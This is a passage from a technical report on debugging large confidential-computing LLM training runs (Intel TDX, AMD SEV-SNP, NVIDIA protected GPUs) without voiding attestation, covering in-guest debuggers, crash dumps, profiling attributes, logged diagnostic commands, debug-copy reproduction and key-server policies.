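Other studies are less reassuring. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) injected faults into GPU matrix multiplications. Some caused brief spikes in the loss, while others made the model's parameters diverge permanently. Recomputing the latest step after detecting a fault was an effective remedy for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that even minor deviations can compound over many updates, though it calls the cumulative effect largely unexplored.

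All of these studies concern hardware faults, which are accidental. A hostile host can choose its changes to look normal, and a detector that checks for strange gradients may miss replaced training examples. The research therefore supports tolerating accidents in a debug VM but provides little evidence about tampering.

Intervals 1 to 96 are as well attested as before, so one debug interval does not void the whole claim. A rollback or an exact replay can restore integrity for the later intervals. Without either, the verifier should accept only that the record supports the run up to checkpoint 96.

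The log's value also depends on who controls the host. A developer that rents machines from a cloud operator might decide to trust the operator for three hours. But if the developer runs its own data center, it controls the host, and an outside verifier may worry that the developer used that time to train on data it never declared. The developer's account of the session can't rule that out, so the verifier should require a rollback or a replay.

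A prompt rollback uses so few GPU-hours that a developer has little reason to ask for an exception. Even if engineers used a debug VM after each of the nine expected interruptions, rolling back every time would take at most 27,648 GPU-hours, just under 4 percent of the run. But the host would get nine chances to copy the weights, each time from a more fully trained model.

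## Debugging a protected training job with debug modes off

Engineers can find many faults in a training job without any debug setting. Intel's and AMD's debug settings open the VM to the host, but a debugger running inside the VM doesn't need the host's help. Intel allows in-guest debugging in production VMs as well as debug VMs, so an engineer can investigate a hang in the second week of a run without relaunching anything. In-guest debugging doesn't change the attestation report, so a verifier can't tell from the report whether anyone has used a debugger on the job.

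### How an in-guest debugger works

On Linux, a debugger such as gdb controls another process through the VM's own kernel, without involving the hypervisor. To set a breakpoint, it overwrites an instruction in that process with INT3, which raises an exception when the processor reaches it. To step through the program one instruction at a time, it has the kernel set a processor flag that raises an exception after every instruction. Both exceptions go to the VM's kernel, which stops the process so that the debugger can read its registers and memory.

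The processor's debug registers can also stop a program when it reads or writes a particular address, which helps an engineer find what overwrote a value. The TDX module saves the VM's debug registers whenever the VM stops and restores them when it resumes, which keeps the VM's breakpoints separate from the host's.

Intel permits most kinds of tracing too. Processor Trace records the path a program takes through its code, and last branch records keep its most recent jumps. The host must allow each of these in a field called XFAM when it creates the VM, so a team that might want them must ask before the run begins. XFAM also appears in the report. Intel discourages writing a trace to shared memory, where the host could read it.

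Schwarz and Rossow (2024) point out in *00SEVen* that in-guest tools can read private memory on AMD machines as well. They also warn that an attacker who controls the VM's operating system can tamper with these tools and their results.

### Getting output past the host

Intel expects the debugger inside the VM to communicate with an engineer's tools over ordinary input and output, which passes through the host. Kleen and Reshetova, in *Intel Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, warn that nothing can protect text on a console that the host can see. The only console they recommend for production is a network console over ssh or something similar. The host then carries encrypted traffic and learns little more than its size and timing. The engineer should also check that the ssh server is inside the attested VM, for example by having the VM put a hash of the server's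 public key in the 64-byte field of its report.

Some familiar debugging shortcuts weaken the VM even though its debug attribute stays off. Using the serial port for early startup messages requires turning off a filter that limits which ports the VM's kernel will use. Intel's hardened kernel also has a startup option, tdx_disable_filter, that lets any device driver load, including drivers that nobody has checked against malicious input from the host. The firmware hashes the kernel's startup options into the runtime measurements, so a verifier can and should reject a VM started with tdx_disable_filter.

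### Hangs

A stack trace lists the function calls that a process is in the middle of. When a job hangs, the engineer collects one from every training process and looks for the process that is doing something different from the rest. The information is all in the VM's own memory, so this works with the GPU in its normal protected mode.

The traces show that a process is waiting for the GPU, but not what the GPU is doing. Nsight can't show this either because it doesn't run in the protected modes. Traces may reveal more about communication between machines. NVIDIA's protected modes don't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card access GPU memory directly, so data for another machine has to pass through the processor's memory.

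### Crashes

When one training process crashes, the VM's kernel can save a core dump, a copy of that process's memory. When the kernel itself crashes, Linux can use kdump, which boots a small second kernel from reserved memory and saves the first kernel's memory to a file. According to the Linux kernel's *Documentation for Kdump*, engineers can filter the file so that it contains only kernel data, then open it in gdb. Filtering makes the file much smaller and leaves out the weights, but it also leaves out the training program, so the filtered file doesn't help with bugs in the training code.

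An unfiltered dump is among the most sensitive files a run produces, because it can contain everything that the host of a debug VM could copy from memory. Gu and colleagues found that the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the training process obtains some of the keys that protect transfers to the GPU. A host that recorded the encrypted transfers could probably decrypt them if it later got an unencrypted dump containing those keys.

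The VM should therefore write its dumps to an encrypted disk, but the second kernel may not be able to unlock one. Xu (2025), in *Support kdump with LUKS encryption by reusing LUKS volume keys*, explains that an administrator may have no chance to type the password after a crash, and that some cloud policies for confidential VMs also cause problems. Xu's solution has the first kernel keep a copy of the disk keys for the second. The change dates from May 2025, according to the *History log of /linux/kernel/crash_dump_dm_crypt.c*. A year later, Xu (2026), in *Bug fixes and enhancements for kdump LUKS support*, was still fixing bugs in it, including one that made dumps fail on machines with five or more disk keys.

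Dumps can fail for other reasons. In Red Hat's *saving vmcore can't complete*, a tester reports that an AMD confidential VM on Azure was still saving its dump after half an hour and left an incomplete file. A Red Hat ticket from November 2025 describes incomplete dumps on Intel confidential VMs but not on AMD ones. A team should therefore crash a test VM on the exact platform it plans to use and open the dump before the run begins.

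Large dumps also keep the other machines waiting. In *Ramdump for Trusted VMs*, Zhang notes that dumping a protected VM on a Qualcomm device can take up a lot of storage and delay the restart. In the 1,024-GPU run from the earlier example, writing 1 TiB at 2 GB per second would take about nine minutes. If the whole job waited, it would waste about 156 GPU-hours.

Some failures leave no crash dump. When a VM terminates because its memory failed an integrity check, the second kernel never starts, so the engineer has only the logs the VM had already sent elsewhere.

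### Slow machines

To find a slow machine, the program has to time the parts of a step separately. Suppose a step normally takes 8 seconds of computation and 2 seconds of exchanging gradients, and one VM starts taking 10 seconds to compute. Every step now takes 12 seconds on every VM. The healthy VMs spend 4 seconds in the exchange because they have to wait for the slow VM, which still spends 2, so the VM with the shortest exchange time is the slow one.

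CUDA's event timers are unreliable in the protected modes, so the program has to wait for the GPU to finish and then read the CPU's clock. Waiting slows training, so it makes sense to time only an occasional step. On Intel machines, the CPU's timestamp counter runs steadily and consistently within a VM, but it may not match real time. Linux would otherwise use kvmclock, which depends on values from the host, and Kleen and Reshetova advise turning it off. Comparing times between VMs requires a time server that the VMs can authenticate.

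NVIDIA's software can also cause the slowdown. In its August 2025 notes, NVIDIA warns that version 2.26.2 of NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, can slow applications by up to 10 percent in Protected PCIe mode. Version 2.26.3 fixes the problem. Engineers who check the library's version first could avoid days of searching for a faulty machine.

### GPU faults

When a program on the GPU accesses an invalid address, the GPU records details of the fault in a buffer. In the protected modes the processor can't read this buffer, so the GPU encrypts the details and copies them to shared memory, where the driver in the VM fetches and decrypts them. Gu and colleagues traced this path by causing faults on purpose. The driver can still handle the fault, and the engineer can look for the driver's numbered error codes in the VM's kernel log. The host can see a counter that advances with each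 fault, but it can't see the details.

Some errors occur only because of the protected mode. A program that tries to access unprotected GPU memory after using protected memory causes a fault, although the same code might run normally on an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA also warns that in Protected PCIe mode, some copies involving memory from another GPU can fail with a general launch error, and one method of synchronizing several GPUs fails with an illegal address error. Both errors look like ordinary programming mistakes, so the engineer should check NVIDIA's list of limitations before searching the code.

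The engineer needs the operator's help with other faults. For example, NVIDIA's Hopper firmware 1.6.0 increased the risk that a GPU would disappear from the PCIe connection after a power cycle, and only rebooting the whole machine brings it back.

| Fault | What works inside the VM | What is missing on a protected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hang | Stack traces, breakpoints, single-stepping | A view of the program running on the GPU |
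| Crash | Core dumps and kernel dumps to an encrypted disk | NVIDIA doesn't specify whether GPU crash dumps work |
| Slow machine | Processor timers, application logs | Nsight, GPU counters, reliable CUDA event timers |
| GPU fault | Fault details and error codes from the driver | Most GPU registers that the host could normally read |

### Attributes that permit profiling

Intel has three attributes between full protection and debug mode. They are in the same field as DEBUG, so they also appear in the attestation report.

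**PERFMON** lets software in the VM use the processor's performance counters, for example to find out why data loading is slow. It gives a VM eight programmable counters and up to seven with fixed purposes. The TDX module saves and restores the counters when the VM stops and resumes, which slows each switch.

A profile made this way can still be wrong. When a counter overflows, the processor sends an interrupt through the host, which can delay it, drop it or send false ones. Intel recommends having the processor write its samples into memory instead. The host can also limit which events a VM may count. If the VM tries to count a forbidden event, the request appears to succeed but the counter stays off, so the engineer could easily mistake the missing counts for a real result.

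**HGS_PLUS_PROF** keeps the processor's hardware-guided scheduling profile active while the VM runs, and **PMT_PROF** does the same for telemetry that leaves the processor by a separate route. Intel warns that both could leak information through side channels. Neither gives the engineer inside the VM a new tool, so there is little reason to allow them for a training job.

A verifier that tests only the lowest byte of the attributes rejects HGS_PLUS_PROF and PMT_PROF but accepts PERFMON, because PERFMON is bit 63. A production VM with PERFMON on has the attributes 0x8000000010000000. A team that uses exact matching has to add this value to its policy before the run.

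The host can still learn something about a confidential VM when PERFMON is off. On platforms with a newer profiling feature, two of the processor's fixed counters keep counting cycles while the VM runs, unless it has PERFMON or DEBUG on, so the host gets a rough measure of how busy the VM is. AMD machines in production also have side channels, and *SNPeek* describes an open-source toolkit for tracing and measuring them.

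### Monitors with more privilege than the operating system

An ordinary in-guest debugger depends on the VM's kernel, so it can't work if the kernel has frozen. AMD offers a way around this by dividing a VM into four privilege levels, from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that each level has its own read, write and execute permissions for each memory page. Software at level 0 can read all of the VM's memory and hide its own from an operating system running at a less privileged level.

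*00SEVen* uses privilege levels to inspect a VM from within. Schwarz and Rossow run a small program at level 0 that lets the VM's owner read memory and registers and pause the operating system. The owner connects over an encrypted channel tied to the VM's attestation report. The report includes the privilege level of the software that requested it, so a program at level 1 can't pass as the one at level 0.

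The monitor adds no overhead to the VM's work while nobody is using it. Ten typical checks, such as listing the running processes, had median times of 69 to 204 milliseconds over a network, compared with 68 to 151 milliseconds using a standard tool on an unprotected VM. The slowest part is sending pages one at a time. Reading one page over an encrypted local connection took about 0.16 milliseconds. At that rate, someone could use the monitor to copy one VM's 8.75 GB share of the 70-billion-parameter model's weights in just under six minutes.

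*00SEVen* needs a modified hypervisor, so a developer who rents machines can use it only if the operator installs the changes. The monitor also relies on the hypervisor to pause the operating system, so a hostile host could delay the pause. Once the monitor has locked the paused system, though, the host can't resume it early.

For Intel machines, Schwarz and Rossow suggest TD partitioning, which allows several nested VMs inside one confidential VM, but didn't build a version for it. Swidowski and colleagues covered TD partitioning in their security review of module 1.5. Arm's confidential VMs have no equivalent of AMD's levels, and *RealmEye* (2026) describes a separate design for Arm.

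A monitor can also control which programs run. In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) built one for AMD VMs that hashes each executable file and shared library before Linux allows it to run, compares the hash with a signed policy, and logs the decision. It adds each log entry to a register in a virtual TPM at level 0, so a verifier can replay the log and detect missing or altered entries. With the monitor, starting a program took 1.11 times as long for 4 KB of code and 9.19 times as long for 1 MB. A training job starts most of its programs once and then runs for weeks, so this delay should hardly matter.

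The restrictions may matter more. The monitor blocks programs from turning ordinary memory that doesn't come from a file into executable code, but machine learning software often compiles code while it runs. The monitor also checks compiled files but not the scripts they read, so once the policy approves the Python interpreter, the monitor doesn't distinguish the training script from one that copies the weights.

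### Why a clean report proves less than it seems to

Suppose an engineer logs in to one VM during the run and attaches gdb to a training process. With a few commands, the engineer could print a batch of licensed data, copy the checkpoint key or change the learning rate. The debug field would still be off, and the launch and runtime measurements would still match the approved values.

After someone opens a debugging session inside the guest, the attestation report is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim that only the approved code ran. In this respect, an in-guest session can be worse than a debug VM, whose report at least shows that debugging was possible.

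Whether anyone can open a shell or attach a debugger depends on the software in the image. A data owner or an outside verifier needs to know this, but it doesn't matter to a developer worried only about the cloud operator.

The simplest approach is to use an image with no login or debugger, which leaves the engineer with only the logs and timers the team built in beforehand. That may be too strict for a job that might fail several times in 30 days, so a team could allow a few diagnostic commands under tight rules.

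### Four safeguards for diagnostic commands

The approved image could include a fixed set of debugging commands, such as one that prints stack traces and one that prints recent GPU errors, with no general-purpose shell. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes how to stop anyone from replacing such programs. The system keeps a tree of hashes over every block of its main disk and puts the top hash in the kernel image, so a verifier that approves the kernel image also approves the disk.

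The set must not include gdb, because gdb can write to memory and call any function in the program. Even a simple command can be dangerous if it accepts a file name or an expression as an argument. Diagnostic tools must also treat anything they read from the host as hostile. Kleen and Reshetova warn that test tools make many attacks possible when they read device registers without careful checks.

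Before running each command, the diagnostic service writes an entry to a log and extends a runtime measurement register with the entry's hash. If the host deletes the log, the verifier can't reproduce the register's value and should reject the VM.

Every command changes the register, so a key server that accepts only one exact value would refuse the VM its next key after a harmless stack trace. The verifier instead has to replay the log from the approved value and check that each entry is an allowed command.

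The register also provides no evidence about commands that bypass the service, because an engineer with full control of the VM's kernel could run them without logging them. Putting the service at AMD's level 0 would protect the log, but Mao and Chang still assume that the VM's kernel passes every relevant event to their monitor. The team must therefore review the image to confirm that the service is the only way in.

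A stack trace that leaves the VM needs function names and line numbers, but it should omit local variables because they can contain data or keys. Error messages that print the value that caused the error should stay inside the VM for the same reason.

A size limit alone would not be enough, because a 32-byte checkpoint key would fit into a single reply. A limit of 64 KB per command would help protect the weights, since an insider would need about 133,500 commands to extract one VM's 8.75 GB share, which would be obvious in the log. To protect small secrets too, the filter should allow only function names that appear in the approved image, rather than trying to recognize and remove secrets.

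The service could require two people to sign each request. This would stop a single dishonest engineer, but it gives an outside verifier little assurance if both people work for the developer. A data owner or an auditor would have to hold one of the keys. That party would then need someone available at night, because 1,024 idle GPUs waste about 171 GPU-hours every ten minutes.

None of the systems described here combines all four safeguards, and the published tests of their parts don't cover a large training job.

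Some faults will need more than a fixed set of commands. For these, the image could include an emergency command that makes the service record its use in the register and then open a full shell. The verifier would treat that interval like one with a debug VM and require a rollback or an exact replay. The host still wouldn't have had access to the memory, so the developer could still claim secrecy against the operator.

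### One hang from alert to stack dump

Suppose the 1,024-GPU run uses an image with these safeguards, and training stops at 02:00 on day 12. The times and the cause are invented.

1. At 02:03, monitoring software raises an alert because no step has finished for three minutes.
2. The engineer reads the encrypted timing logs. They show that 1,023 processes have entered the gradient exchange, and that one process on VM 57 has not.
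3. The engineer signs a request for stack traces that names VM 57 and includes a number that nobody has used before. The data owner's representative signs it too.
4. The service in VM 57 checks both signatures, the VM's name and the number. It then logs the request and extends the register.
5. The service collects the traces from the VM's eight training processes and removes everything except function names and line numbers. It logs a hash of the result, extends the register again and sends the result over the encrypted connection.
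6. At 02:15, the engineer sees seven processes waiting in the gradient exchange. The eighth is waiting for the disk to return the next file of training data.

The host controls the disk, so the engineer asks the operator to check it. The operator uses ordinary host tools to find a failing storage device and doesn't need access to the VM's memory.

Before anyone shuts down VM 57, the engineer requests a last attestation report, because the runtime registers disappear with the VM. If R₀ is the register's approved value before the command, the report should contain R₂:

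R₁ = hash(R₀ ‖ hash(request entry))
R₂ = hash(R₁ ‖ hash(output entry))

The verifier calculates R₂ from the log and compares it with the value in the report. If the service had run any other command, the values would differ. The report and log go into the training record. A replacement VM joins after its own attestation.

The job lost 256 GPU-hours in the 15 minutes between the hang and the diagnosis. The restart also loses up to three hours of work since the last checkpoint, with or without the stack traces. If the engineer had restarted at once on the same machine, the job might have hung again on the same disk.

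If VM 57's kernel had frozen, the service could not have replied. On an AMD machine with a monitor at level 0, the engineer could still have read the stacks from memory, though the request would have needed the same approval and logging. Without such a monitor, the engineer would have had to relaunch the VM and lose the evidence.

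## Reproducing a failure on a separate debug machine

Engineers can't diagnose some faults with tools inside the VM because they need a debugger on the host or a profile of the GPU. For these faults, they can start a small copy of the job on another machine and turn on the debug settings there. The run's own VMs stay in production mode, and the training record doesn't have to cover the copy because nothing it produces goes back into the run. The copy may not reproduce the failure, though, because it doesn't have the real data or weights.

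### Building the copy

The engineer should change as little as possible between the run and the copy, and turn on debugging last:

1. Load the run's software image on the same model of GPU. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), training can repeat exactly on one platform and software release, but nobody guarantees identical results across GPU types or framework versions. NVIDIA also doesn't support CUDA's features for mixing toolkit and driver versions in its protected modes, so a slightly different image may fail for reasons of its own.
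2. Create new keys for the copy's disks, checkpoints and logins, and block its network access to the run's VMs, so that it can't fetch their weights.
3. Use public or synthetic text with the same batch size and sequence lengths as the real data. Start the model from random weights, or use a smaller model if the full one doesn't fit.
4. Set the random seeds and the step number from the run's logs. The step number often determines the learning rate and the position in the data, and some code runs only at certain steps, such as the code that saves checkpoints.
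5. Run the copy with full protection and wait for the fault. Then relaunch it with one debug setting at a time.

The last step matters because a debug setting can change how the software behaves. Linux, for example, handles some memory faults differently in an Intel debug VM. If the fault disappears when the engineer changes one setting, that setting is probably the reason.

The copy on the debug machine can't always match the original run's layout. On Hopper, developer tools mode limits each VM to one GPU, though the CPU's debug setting doesn't impose this limit.

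### How the key server keeps real data out

Someone will eventually point the debug copy at the real dataset by mistake. The copy's attestation reports show the debug setting and the GPU mode, so a key server that checks both will refuse to release the key. The engineer will get an error message, and the dataset will stay encrypted.

Google's Confidential Space provides this separation through its production and debug images, either of which can run the customer's container. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, the production image is for real data and locks the operator out, while the debug image is for other data and gives the operator root access. When a program fails on the production image, the operator sees only the message "workload finished with a non-zero return code", and the VM normally stops. On the debug image, the VM stays on so that an engineer can log in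 and inspect it. This arrangement suits a developer who rents machines and has no access to the hypervisor.

The container has the same hash on both images, so a data owner who approves only that hash would release the data to either one. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* describes an additional check for the label STABLE, which Google attaches to supported production images and never to debug images. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), who reviewed the service for Google in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, warned that data owners might leave this check out of their policies on AWS, Amazon's cloud. An attacker could then run the approved program on a debug image and steal the token that gives access to the data. The reviewers listed no existing control against this and recommended clearer guidance.

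AWS avoids this mistake in Nitro Enclaves, its isolated environments. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave in debug mode reports all-zero measurements, so a policy that requires an approved image rejects it without a separate debug rule. Verifiers of Intel and AMD VMs need that rule.

Other vendors separate debugging from production in different ways. Tinfoil's *Debug mode* describes a debug instance with its own web address, which the company's client software refuses to connect to. Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging* describes a debug shell that opens only after two independent changes, one to the security policy and one to the deployment file, so a single careless edit can't open it.

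### Which faults reappear

Logic errors are the easiest to reproduce. If the program always masks the wrong tokens when it computes the loss, it will do so with random weights and public text too. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a mismatch of this kind between two training frameworks at ByteDance. The system records a short fingerprint of the data at each major operation, then compares a suspect run with a reference run to find the first operation where the fingerprints differ. It helped diagnose 20 production bugs, 11 of them long-standing. In a debug copy, both runs can use substitute data.

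Errors that depend on particular data may not reappear on a debug machine. Zhou and colleagues describe a training run on a thousand GPUs that triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts repeated experiments for five days without finding the cause, a timing error in one GPU routine that corrupted a few rows of a table when rare patterns of tokens occurred. The routine ran only for inputs of at most 3,072 indices, so larger synthetic batches would never have run it.

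The first visible difference in that run's loss was about 0.00001. In *TrainSDC*, the losses of healthy repeat runs of a model with 135 million parameters differed by up to 0.0093 at the same step. The models aren't the same, but an engineer who compared only loss curves would have little chance of noticing such an error.

A VM in the run could produce a disguised batch by replacing every token with another from a random table, which keeps the sequence lengths and the pattern of repeated tokens. This could be enough to reproduce a fault that depends on those features. But the replacement works like a simple substitution cipher, which someone can break by counting how often each symbol occurs, so the data owner should treat a large disguised sample as a disclosure.

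Zhou and colleagues argue that engineers can usually reproduce rare timing errors, because a training job may call the same operation thousands of times per step. A small copy of the job makes far fewer calls. If an error occurs once a day on average in a 1,024-GPU job and is equally likely on every GPU, it would occur about once every 128 days in an eight-GPU copy. An error that needs traffic between VMs may never occur in a copy with one VM, and a breakpoint can change the timing enough to hide an error. The engineer would do better to run the suspect operation alone in a loop.

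Some errors depend on the weights, such as a number that overflows only after two weeks of training. The logged seeds aren't enough to recreate those weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model several times with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors already differed slightly. After 100 steps, the distance between two runs was about 2 percent of the size of the weights. One full rerun on different hardware ended 94 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed did.

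Chang and colleagues had not turned on the settings that force GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. ByteDance did, and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. The settings seem worth using in an attested run, which may need exact replay anyway to clear a suspect interval, but the developer has to turn them on before the run starts.

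### Faults of one physical device

If a defective GPU caused the failure, a copy of the job on another machine will run normally. That result is useful because hardware faults often look like software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe a shape mismatch, normally a sign of a programming mistake, that came from a GPU counting tokens incorrectly. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and six had sudden loss spikes at varying steps while others ran cleanly. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) likewise traces occasional loss spikes to a single faulty GPU.

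Such faults are common enough to plan for. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. Meta's figures, which Zheng and colleagues cite, work out to one per 3.2 million. At those rates, the example run of 737,280 GPU-hours has about a 20 to 30 percent chance of at least one incident.

The engineer could remove the suspect server from the run and start the debug copy there, but substitute data often fails to trigger the defect. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of such devices, because the errors depended on the data and on which unit of the chip did the work. When they replayed the exact workload that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million replays.

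An operator can find a bad GPU without a debug setting. ByteDance's system gives two halves of the cluster identical input and compares hashes of the results, which slows training by about 3 percent during the test. It then replays the failing step on the suspect group and a healthy group to find where their results first differ. The system has handled 40 incidents, and training resumes within an hour of isolating the faulty group. Since the method needs only hashes, it should also work inside production confidential VMs, letting the operator find and replace the GPU while the weights and data stay protected.

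### Slowdowns caused by the protection

A slowdown caused by encryption should reappear on any machine with the same protection. Synthetic data works well for reproducing it, because the slowdown depends on the size and number of transfers rather than their contents. The engineer can profile the copied workload in developer tools mode, which still encrypts the transfers.

The engineer first has to confirm that protection is causing the slowdown, because ordinary differences between machines can exceed the 10 to 13 percent overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell. *GUARD*, a system for screening out slow machines, cut the variation in step time between runs from 20 percent to 1 percent. Comparing a protected server with an unprotected one might therefore measure only the difference between the two machines. It is safer to time the same job on one server with the GPUs' confidential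 computing mode off, then on, then in developer tools mode, resetting the GPUs each time.

A short profile can be enough to find a bottleneck. Chang and colleagues traced 50 training steps on eight H200 GPUs with Nsight Systems and found that communication ran 74 percent of the time and computation 17 percent. Changing how the GPUs divided the training state made the profiled stage about three times as fast. A protected Hopper VM doesn't allow an eight-GPU profile like this one.

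### When only the real weights or data reproduce the fault

If the failure never appears with the substitutes, the developer can keep the replay inside production VMs. Spare VMs pass attestation as usual, receive the real checkpoint and repeat the failing steps while software like OpGuard records fingerprints. The engineer learns which operation went wrong without seeing the data. Repeating a whole interval takes 3,072 GPU-hours, the same as the replay in the earlier example, and the fingerprinting software must already be in the approved image. If the fault is in a GPU routine, the engineer may learn where it occurs but not why.

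The developer could instead turn on debug mode on a server that it physically controls. The developer then acts as the host, so the cloud operator sees nothing. This requires matching hardware, and the example model's full training state of 840 GB would not fit on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. A production VM can re-encrypt the checkpoint with a one-time key for the transfer, so the run's key never reaches the debug machine. This option cannot help with a defect in one of the operator's GPUs.

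The remaining option is to debug on the rented machine with real weights or data and accept that the operator may copy them. The developer can limit what is exposed by using the earliest checkpoint that still fails and only the batch that triggers the fault. In the earlier example, one VM's batch for one step has 64 sequences, or about 524,000 tokens.

| Choice | Developer | Data owner | Outside verifier | Cloud operator |
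|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-guest tools only | Slower diagnosis, and possibly no answer | Must review the diagnostic software | Must review the software and its log | Supplies spare machines |
| Developer's own machine | Needs matching servers | Must trust the developer with any real data | Must account for weights outside attested machines | No cost |
| Accepted disclosure | May lose control of the weights | May lose control of the disclosed data | Must exclude what the machine held from the secrecy claim | Can't show that it never had access |

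The data owner should hold the keys to its own data, so that the developer can't choose the second or third option on the owner's behalf. An outside verifier who worries about undeclared training may object to the second option even when the data is public, since the developer could continue training the exported weights in private. Under all three options, the main run keeps its integrity as long as it uses nothing from the copy.

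### Bringing the fix back into the run

The engineer shouldn't copy repaired files from the debug machine, because its host could have altered them. Tinfoil discards edits made in a debug instance unless the developer commits them to the source repository and publishes a new release. A training team can follow the same rule by building a clean image from reviewed source, then test it in a production VM with substitute data.

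The new image has a different hash. The fix changes the launch measurement, the runtime measurement, or both, depending on where it is, and the key server rejects the repaired job until someone approves the new values. Approving each hash by hand gives the data owner a chance to read the change, but it could become a burden. ByteDance had about 105 restarts a day for code or data changes.

A policy can approve the signer of an image instead of its hash. AWS includes a measurement of the signing certificate for this purpose, so a key's policy can stay the same when the image changes. Google's policies can also check for a particular signature. But if the developer holds the only signing key, it can release new code without the data owner's agreement. Requiring the data owner's signature as well prevents this, but the data owner must then review every release.

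Google warns against requiring the LATEST label for long jobs, because an image loses the label after about a month and a VM running it then fails its next attestation. The STABLE label lasts about six months, though Google can withdraw it earlier because of a serious vulnerability.

Once the new image is approved, the developer should remove the old one from the policy, or a restarted VM could rejoin with the faulty code. All 128 VMs then restart from the last checkpoint before the fault began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. The training record should contain both hashes, the interval where the new code took over, the source changes and the names of the approvers. The developer should also keep the old image, because an exact replay of the earlier intervals requires the code that ran them.
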